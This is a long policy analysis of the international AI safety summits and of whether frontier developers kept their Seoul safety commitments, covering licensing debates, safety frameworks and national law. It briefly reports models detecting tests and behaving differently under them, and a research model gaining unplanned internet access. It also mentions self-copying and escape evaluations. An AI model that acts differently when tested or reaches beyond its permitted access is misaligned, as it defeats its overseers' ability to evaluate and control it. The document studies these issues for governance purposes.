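The Paris and New Delhi summits produced no binding rules, even though they turned to jobs, inclusion and the environment. The groups that wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit in 2023 had wanted summits to deal with AI's effects on workers and on people without power. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that Amnesty International, which had signed that letter, called the New Delhi summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". This weakens the claim that companies used talk of extreme risks to distract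 governments from regulating, because the emphasis on frontier risks was not the only obstacle to the laws these groups wanted.

The summits give some support to the argument for corrosive capture. In Seoul, companies promised to meet a condition for releasing their models. In Paris, leaders noted the promise but did not ask who had kept it, and the New Delhi texts did not mention it. As the summits went on, governments put less public pressure on companies that had promised safety frameworks, which benefited any company whose framework was late or weak. But Carpenter and Moss also require evidence that the industry acted to bring about this benefit.

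Their standard also requires an account of the public interest, which became harder to give as the summits grew. Brakel would say that New Delhi neglected the public interest by leaving out loss of control. A health minister in a country with few doctors might reply that access to AI matters more to the public there. A summit could pursue both aims by asking companies for usage data and asking whether they had published their safety frameworks. The development agenda therefore doesn't explain why New Delhi's texts included only the first request.

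Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, which discussed tests for dangerous capabilities and the kind of "if-then" promises that companies had made in Seoul. Governments had this evidence but chose not to build on it in the summit's declaration.

### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and keeping that use trustworthy, responsible and safe. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l’IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants AI governance to become "operational". However, the published plans mention no binding duties and no review of what companies promised in Seoul.

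La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports, however, that the Swiss government requires that sponsors have no influence over the 2027 summit, which will cost about six million francs. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Abu Dhabi, one of its emirates, owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments.

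Britain has meanwhile returned to safety by another route. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
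- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second would bring back incident reports, which the Seoul text left out, and the third would strengthen outside checks, which the Seoul text made optional. So far, though, the compact contains no legal duty, deadline or penalty. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The institute will publish proposed international standards "for discussion". Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the announcement, which shows that they had access to him but doesn't show what they asked for.

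The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These limits make a detailed technical standard hard to write, and they also undermine the Seoul arrangement, in which each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate.

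Burnham's government wants international agreement on AI before it introduces a law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Any British law therefore depends on a difficult negotiation. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the agreement needs both the United States and China. The New Delhi declaration is the only summit declaration both countries have endorsed since Trump returned to office.

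## Did any summit text create a licence or another barrier to entry?

No summit text created a licence or requires companies to get permission before they develop or release a model. But it was reasonable in 2023 to fear that the summits would lead to licensing, because OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly called for it that May and the organisers of the Bletchley summit put it on the agenda.

### How a licence could protect incumbents

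A licensing law would require developers to get official permission before they build or release certain models. It can favour established companies even if officials treat every applicant alike, because much of the cost of complying is the same for small and large applicants.

In an invented example, a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, audits, security and legal advice. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the licence, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

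Requiring a licence only for models that are very expensive to train would remove most of this problem, at least until a small developer wants to train one. A $10 million licence costs five times as much as training a $2 million model, so a small developer that needs the licence may give up. The same licence adds only 1 per cent to the cost of training a $1 billion model, and a company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $10 million.

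Giving officials discretion can also help incumbents. An agency has to decide what counts as safe enough, which may take months. A large company can keep selling its existing models while it waits and hire people who know how the agency works. A start-up with one product earns nothing until the agency decides.

Finally, a licence could require a company to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model when something goes wrong, which the developer of an open model cannot do. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but it would also remove competitors whose models are often free.

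### The licences that companies requested in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit the results. He thought it would be easiest to decide who needed a licence by computing power, but he preferred to decide by what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents.

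Altman said he did not want to slow down start-ups, researchers or open-source projects working on a smaller scale. He also said the licences were meant for models much more powerful than those of the day. His proposal would therefore have done little to exclude the rivals OpenAI had in 2023, or to burden OpenAI itself at the time.

The senators were already receptive to Altman's idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, raised licensing himself and compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a permit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker also supported a federal agency for AI. The industry was less united, and Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. She argued for rules on particular uses of AI instead.

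Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. Projects below "a significant capability threshold" would be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

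Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed Altman's call on 25 May and proposed the most detailed scheme. Its *Governing AI* (2023) called for licences to develop and to deploy highly capable models. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous abilities and have outside experts test the model. The data centres that ran such models would also need licences. Microsoft offered to help governments decide which models to cover and what applicants must do.

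Microsoft had a commercial interest in its licensing proposal. It had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models, and it sold access to GPT-4 through its own cloud service. The company pointed out that developers could build and license their own data centres instead of renting from Microsoft. But the proposal would have made open release practically impossible for the most capable models, because they would have been allowed to run only in licensed data centres, and anyone can run a model elsewhere once its weights are published. Smaller open models would not have been affected.

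### The objection from supporters of open models

In an interview shortly before the Bletchley summit, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He also said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

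Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

There was some evidence of a commercial motive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping its technology closed, according to Fortune (2023). However, he was explaining how OpenAI treated its own models, not how it wanted the law to treat other people's. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta's strategy relied on open models. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology leaders on both sides as lobbying hard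 for rules that would favour them.

The claim that companies had invented the danger to get such rules is much weaker. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent researchers to warn of extinction, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Elon Musk, who had founded xAI that year and so was a challenger himself, answered that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage".

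More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. The signatories included Ng, LeCun, Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. They warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition, and they wanted lower barriers for new developers. They accepted that open models carry risks but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer overall.

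The statement did not mention licences or specify which regulation would be wrong, and it could hardly have done so because its signatories disagreed about binding rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who signed it, wanted such rules and thought the industry had captured the summit, while Ng, who also signed, feared that they would go too far.

Some of the anger that week was about President Biden's executive order. Platformer reported that critics saw the order's reporting threshold as an arbitrary limit on developing new models. It replied that even challengers were asking governments to intervene.

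Several challengers joined the voluntary testing agreement at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Mistral, Inflection and xAI as participants, alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral's chief executive had signed a warning about the wrong kind of regulation just days before his company joined, which suggests that Mistral did not consider the agreement a serious threat. This is not strong evidence, because a young company has other reasons to accept an invitation to meet world leaders.

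Lewis Liu, who ran the software company Eigen Technologies, said start-ups feared that large companies could control and stifle open-source AI, according to City A.M.'s *AI*. The British government knew about this worry. Its AI minister told the same newspaper that he would "absolutely hate" to see the big laboratories capture regulation.

### What the declarations oblige anyone to do

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments "affirm" something five times, "resolve" to do something four times and "encourage" something once. They affirm principles, including that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They resolve to work together and support research, and they encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

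None of these verbs creates a duty for a company. The declaration uses "must" only once, to say that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", and does not specify who must consider it. Governments also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. That wording neither rules out licences nor recommends them.

The Seoul summit texts created no licence. In the leaders' text, as published by the Australian government, they "affirm" their dedication to cooperation, "recognize" the particular responsibility of frontier developers and "call for" more joint work. They also "support" efforts to create safety institutes and other bodies, including "supervisory bodies", but give those bodies no powers. The ministers who met the next day "encourage" developers to assess and prevent harm, and "resolve" to work on further scientific reports.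 They also recognise their role in setting up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI "in our respective jurisdictions", so any licence would have to come from national or European law.

The ministers' most direct statement about market entry favours newcomers. They said they were "committed" to making AI-related resources easier to obtain, particularly for small companies, start-ups and universities. They promised no money or computing power, so the commitment does little to help start-ups.

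| Text | Provision most like a barrier | Why it keeps nobody out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Frontier developers are responsible for safety, including through testing | It sets no test that a model has to pass |
| Bletchley testing statement | Governments should see that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release | Governments get no power to block a release |
| Seoul Declaration | Support for supervisory bodies | It leaves their creation and powers to each country |
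| Seoul commitments | A company withholds a model if it cannot keep the risks below its threshold | Only signatories make the promise, and each sets its own threshold |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | It attaches no consequence to crossing one |

None of these texts requires a permit or a minimum amount of capital or computing power, and none imposes a legal ban or a penalty. The later texts from Paris and New Delhi don't either. The promise to withhold a model comes closest to a ban, but a new company can avoid it by not signing.

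### What Bletchley discussed without adopting

Licensing was on the programme at Bletchley, in the sixth of eight roundtables on the first day, which considered what national policymakers should do. The UK government described its subject as policies for managing frontier risks, "including monitoring, accountability mechanisms, licensing, and approaches to open-source AI models". The published summary of the discussion mentions neither licensing nor open-source models. It says that regulation and innovation should go hand in hand, and gives as examples product safety laws and sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

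The summary shows only that the organisers thought licences worth discussing and that the discussion produced no recommendation. It doesn't explain why, so it is not evidence that companies had licensing removed. The participants may have disagreed about licences, run out of time or decided against them.

The second roundtable, on unpredictable advances in AI, discussed open models. Its summary warns that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities, and calls this a matter of "particular concern". It also says open models help transparency and research, and proposes further discussion instead of a restriction.

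The third roundtable, on loss of control, went further. Its summary suggests that governments might need greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", and adds that their value would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from evading them. A pause on only the largest models could have given smaller companies time to catch up, but a pause that stopped everyone from building better models would have kept the leaders ahead.

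The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the next day, listed "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. Several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The model would then have to pass through "gates" before deployment. Such a gate is in effect a licence requirement if an official decides whether the model may pass.

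Six months later, the Seoul commitments included something like an approval step, but each company decided whether its own model passed. This was easier on both newcomers and incumbents than official approval would have been, and newcomers did not have to apply to anyone.

### Entry-barrier capture in the texts

The summit texts do not support the charge that established companies used the summits to obtain rules against their rivals. OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly asked for licensing, and both attended Bletchley, but no licence resulted. A declaration could not have created one by itself. Governments could have called on each other to license frontier models, and critics would have had good reason to treat that as a victory for the incumbents, but no summit text included such a call.

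This does not prove that officials resisted pressure, because there is no public evidence that any company pressed for licences at the summits themselves. Altman's enthusiasm also faded, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

Proposals resembling licensing returned in the summer of 2026, outside the summits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three that the heads of the leading companies published within five weeks. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis prefers a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the government, that would begin with voluntary reviews and could later make them a condition of selling a model. Altman proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify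 countries and companies.

Critics repeated the 2023 warning that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for companies with large legal and security teams. The American government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Those restrictions affected incumbents, but mainly because the government was worried about the most capable models, which incumbents had built.

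### Could voluntary standards still keep rivals out?

A voluntary standard can become a barrier to entry if buyers, investors or insurers insist on it. A government department might buy AI only from companies that have published a safety framework. An investor might treat the lack of a framework as a sign of poor management, and an insurer might charge a developer more if no outsider had tested its models. A start-up would then have to meet the standard to stay in business, even though no law required it.

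Microsoft's 2023 paper shows how this could work in public procurement. The company proposed an executive order requiring suppliers of critical AI systems to the American government to declare that they followed a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Critical systems were those that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Microsoft said its own internal standard was already "closely aligned" with the framework, so it would have had less to change than a supplier starting from nothing. But it also suggested guidance for small and medium-sized organisations, and suppliers could have certified themselves, which is much cheaper than paying for an audit.

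That proposal concerned an American framework, not a summit text. At Bletchley, the fourth roundtable called public procurement an opportunity for governments to put their ways of evaluating technology into practice, but its summary proposed no condition for suppliers. No public buyer, investor or insurer is known to have refused to deal with a developer because it had not signed the Seoul commitments. Tender documents, insurance terms or testimony from a start-up that had lost a contract could reveal such a refusal.

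Even if buyers insisted on the Seoul commitments, most newcomers could probably meet them, because a company may write a short framework and choose its own thresholds. A demand for independent testing would be harder to meet, because tests cost money and a small developer might have to wait for an evaluator who already works with large developers.

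## Did the companies keep their summit promises?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework. Four of the leading developers have since weakened or dropped their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also held back models or paused training in 2026, although their own policies are a better explanation for this than the summits.

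### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. By December of that year, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks.

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework that predates the Seoul announcement | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A first framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
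| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Two of the companies in the last row, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to European officials, so it may have one that the public cannot see. That would not meet the Seoul promise, which was to publish it.

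Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published their safety frameworks in the first days of February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI published only a draft in time. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates its final version to 20 August 2025, six months late. A week after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their commitments.

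Thirteen of those 16 had no framework when they signed, and seven of the thirteen later published one. Some might have done so anyway, since European law was about to require something similar. But the shared deadline is the simplest explanation for why so many companies published within days of each other. These new frameworks are the clearest effect the summits had on company behaviour.

### How researchers scored the promises

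The Seoul signatories had also affirmed the eight White House commitments of 2023 as current best practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split those commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

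The average company met 53 per cent of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, did worst with 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft, though some had few models of their own to protect and others may have had good reason to keep their security private. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute access to their models. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking, but half of all 16 made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

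The seven companies that negotiated the first version of the commitments averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. That would fit the charge that the commitments ratified what companies were already doing. But the first group also included most of the largest developers, which had more staff to do the work and write about it.

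The scores can't show whether a promise changed anything. A company that had tested its models for years gets the same score as one that started because of its promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that, six months after making such a promise, companies report what they have done differently.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve published frameworks. The team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so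 most companies could have improved a lot by copying their rivals.

The frameworks did best on explaining how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, where nine of the twelve got at least half marks. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk is acceptable, because most used words such as "severe" without saying what would count, even though the Seoul commitments had asked them to set a threshold beyond which a risk is intolerable. Eight of the twelve made no commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

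A company could score low without breaking its word. Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for lacking an internal audit department, for example, though companies never promised in Seoul to set one up. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, left the grading for its July 2026 index to seven outside experts. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including the harm the companies' products had already done and how the companies treat whistleblowers, as well as frameworks. Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

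| Company | White House commitments, to December 2024 | Framework score, 2025 versions | Index grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
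| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The columns measure different things, so Google's fall from 77 to 20 per cent doesn't mean it got worse. The order of the companies is more informative, and OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three columns.

All three studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, so they can underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one with a good document. Stelling and colleagues found that 24 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise. The index records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

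Test results can mislead even when a company reports them honestly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect tests and behave differently during them. Reading a company's documents more closely would not solve that problem.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card, a document reporting the model's abilities and test results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about testing by outsiders.

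Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and others rigorously checked its models. But it also told Time magazine that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

The parliamentarians had a good complaint about openness, but it is hard to prove that Google broke its summit promises. Google had promised to assess the model before deployment, and nobody outside the company can show that it did not. It had also promised to be open about its assessments, but the summit text sets no deadline for any particular model. That text does require companies to explain what part outsiders play in assessments, if any, so Google's vagueness about its testers is the strongest ground for alleging a breach of it. The White House commitments provide a stronger ground, because in them Google had promised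 a public report on each significant new model. For three weeks people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not read such a report. Neither text exempts a model because its developer calls it experimental.

Like Google, OpenAI brought in outsiders late. It told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Tests that finish so late cannot prevent harm from that internal use.

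xAI's conduct is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework included a promise to share test results. The draft also set numerical limits on what a model could do before xAI would respond, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues. When xAI published the final framework a month later, it had removed those limits.

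xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody. But it had promised in Seoul to have a framework by February, so it had only a draft in July because it was late. The final version does contain some numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but noted that the company did not explain what it would do when a model crossed one. A threshold without a response does little to carry out the Seoul promise, which was to decide both in advance.

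### Changes to the promise to stop

Companies agreed in Seoul that they could change their approaches if they told the public and gave reasons. Four of them have since changed their approaches.

| Company and date | Main change | Did it explain the change? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Yes, and it promised to announce any such adjustment |
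| xAI, August 2025 | It dropped the draft's limits on capability and made outside testing of safeguards optional | Not clearly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may justify a release by how little risk the model adds to that from competitors' models | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It dropped its promise to pause even if others do not | Yes, at length |

xAI and Google DeepMind have the weakest case under the clause. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new versions of both frameworks and found that several firm promises had become vague or optional. xAI had planned to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies, for instance, and now says only that it may do so. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that roughly doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new version refers to "substantially accelerating" progress and gives no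 figure. Either company may have had sound technical reasons, but the Seoul clause required it to publish them.

Anthropic did publish its reasons. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, it cited a collective action problem, in which less careful companies can carry on and overtake a careful one that stops. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of Anthropic's policy by November 2026. The old versions remain public, so anyone can see what changed.

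Whether good reasons are enough depends on how one reads the clause. Read literally, it covers the approaches in all eight paragraphs, including the promise to stop, so a company could abandon that promise at any time as long as it explained why. On a stricter reading, the clause allows for progress in the science of testing and managing risk, which was the companies' stated reason for including it. Competition is a different kind of reason, and the companies made no exception for it in May 2024, although they already knew about it.

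The stricter reading fits the purpose of the commitments better, because a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. On that reading, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all done less than they promised, though Anthropic and OpenAI have at least been open about it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has also weakened its promise.

There is a serious argument for what Anthropic did. The Seoul promise left out the escape clause in METR's original proposal, so it was stricter than the designers of such policies had thought wise. A company that admits it would not stop alone may also be more useful to governments than one that leaves its promise in place and then breaks it under pressure.

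Such exceptions reinforce each other. If two companies each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when the other does, one lapse frees both to do so, and each can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk. Reacting to Anthropic's change, Chris Painter of METR worried that danger could rise gradually, with no clear moment at which anyone has to act.

The summits could have reduced this problem. If governments had set the common thresholds they planned in Seoul, a company that stopped would have had some assurance that its rivals were supposed to stop at the same point. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they could support a slowdown or pause, but none had offered to go first. They wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify.

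### Models and training held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless made some sacrifices for safety. In May 2025 Anthropic added its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the danger level that requires them.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and had found thousands of them in major operating systems and browsers. In June the company released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access. Anthropic chose the first restriction itself, but the government imposed the second under export-control law, so the second is not evidence that voluntary promises work.

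OpenAI went further that autumn. The company said in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

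These decisions weaken the claim that company promises are only for show, since delaying a release costs money and helps competitors. But they are poor evidence that the summits worked. Both companies had safety frameworks before Seoul, and Jain referred to OpenAI's own standards. California law may also have played a part, because it has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. The companies had commercial reasons for caution too, as a model that deceives users or breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

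Amazon and Naver wrote their first frameworks after Seoul. A company like these withholding a model because of its framework would be better evidence for the summits, but none of these cases fits that description.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

No official body monitors compliance with either set of promises. Wang and colleagues call this a design flaw in the White House commitments, and the governments at Seoul repeated it ten months later. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models, but it does not rule on whether a company has kept its promises. Groups such as METR, SaferAI and The Midas Project do the checking instead, but they can't demand documents or question staff.

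Companies may not tell governments when they find a problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind says only that it "aims" to tell the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with.

A company that missed the Paris deadline risked little beyond bad publicity, since neither host government announced a penalty. Mistral got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute and was mentioned in several critical reports, but it still gets credit for having signed. Some of the institute's reviewers slightly raised the grades of companies without frameworks because they had signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such signatures as "generic".

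California introduced the first financial penalty for breaking a safety framework, a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own policy.

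## Did the voluntary texts delay binding law or supply its content?

Voluntary company practices supplied much of the content of the EU's and California's rules on frontier AI. The rules turned parts of the Seoul commitments into duties that an authority can enforce, although companies still set their own thresholds. Britain, which organised the first summit, had no law on frontier AI in December 2026, but the government's fear of losing investment explains this better than the companies' promises do.

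### What each explanation predicts

Voluntary pledges could affect later laws in two ways. On the **delay hypothesis**, they reduce the pressure to legislate, because ministers can present them as progress and companies can argue that a law is unnecessary or premature. On the **adoption hypothesis**, companies try out a practice, officials learn from it, and legislators then make it compulsory.

If a minister postponed a bill because companies had already promised enough, that would be evidence that the voluntary texts delayed binding law. A law that repeats distinctive ideas from a pledge would be evidence that the texts supplied its content, especially if its drafters say the ideas came from the pledge.

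The same pledge can both delay a binding law and supply its content. Suppose companies promise to publish safety plans, and a government waits two years to see how well this works before making the plans mandatory. The pledge has then done both, and the law requires little that the companies were not already doing.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue in detail that companies' voluntary safety measures delay binding law. They compare these measures to backburning, in which firefighters use a controlled fire to fight an uncontrolled one. In their account, companies present tests of AI models as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look sufficient. The companies also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature. Companies, universities and governments then pay for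 research to improve the tests, and this research makes the voluntary system look more credible.

Companies have argued that the science is too new for detailed rules. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government to concentrate on helping the science of testing mature. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about SB 1047, a California bill, and called the state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

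These quotations don't show that any legislature waited because of the argument. Yew and Judge don't study the summits, and they accept that the tests may be useful. One can consistently think that a test can reveal some dangers but is too unreliable to write into a statute. What happened to actual bills is better evidence for judging their theory.

### Britain's missing law

The British government had decided against regulating AI models before any company made a summit promise. In a March 2023 white paper, it called specific action on foundation models "premature" because such action might stifle innovation and slow AI adoption, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Ministers had preferred for years to let existing regulators deal with particular uses of AI. Rishi Sunak continued this policy when he declined to "rush to regulate" in October 2023.

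Demands for a law continued after the summits. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements, and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man". In February 2024 the government conceded that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, which was more than it had accepted before Bletchley. Weeks after the Seoul summit, and before the July election, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Politicians were promising more than before, when one would expect them to promise less if the pledges had relieved the pressure for a law.

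Labour won the election, and its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, included a plan to legislate on the most powerful models. But the government did not introduce a bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle, by then the minister responsible, pointed out that some of these companies spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and said dealing with them called for "a bit of sense of humility".

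Labour also wanted the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and was counting on AI to help. It had little room to raise taxes or borrow more, so it hoped AI would make public services cheaper. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

Britain's small market gave ministers another reason for caution. A company that disliked British rules could stop offering its models there, whereas it would lose many more customers by leaving the EU market. After Donald Trump returned to office, there was also a risk that his administration would treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Ritchie and colleagues think Britain may have renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to bring its language closer to its allies', though the institute kept its basic objectives.

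All these reasons would have applied even if no company had signed anything in Seoul. They don't rule out industry influence, because a company that can move its investment elsewhere may influence a government without lobbying. But Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires action by the industry, and a minister's fear that companies might leave is not evidence that any threatened to.

Officials' statements give some support to the delay hypothesis. In May 2024 the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", which suggests that ministers found them useful as an answer to calls for regulation. Britain's current policy is a clearer case of delay. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, according to Business Quarter, but Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, wants governments to agree on the Manchester Compact first. He is not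 waiting to see whether companies can keep their promises.

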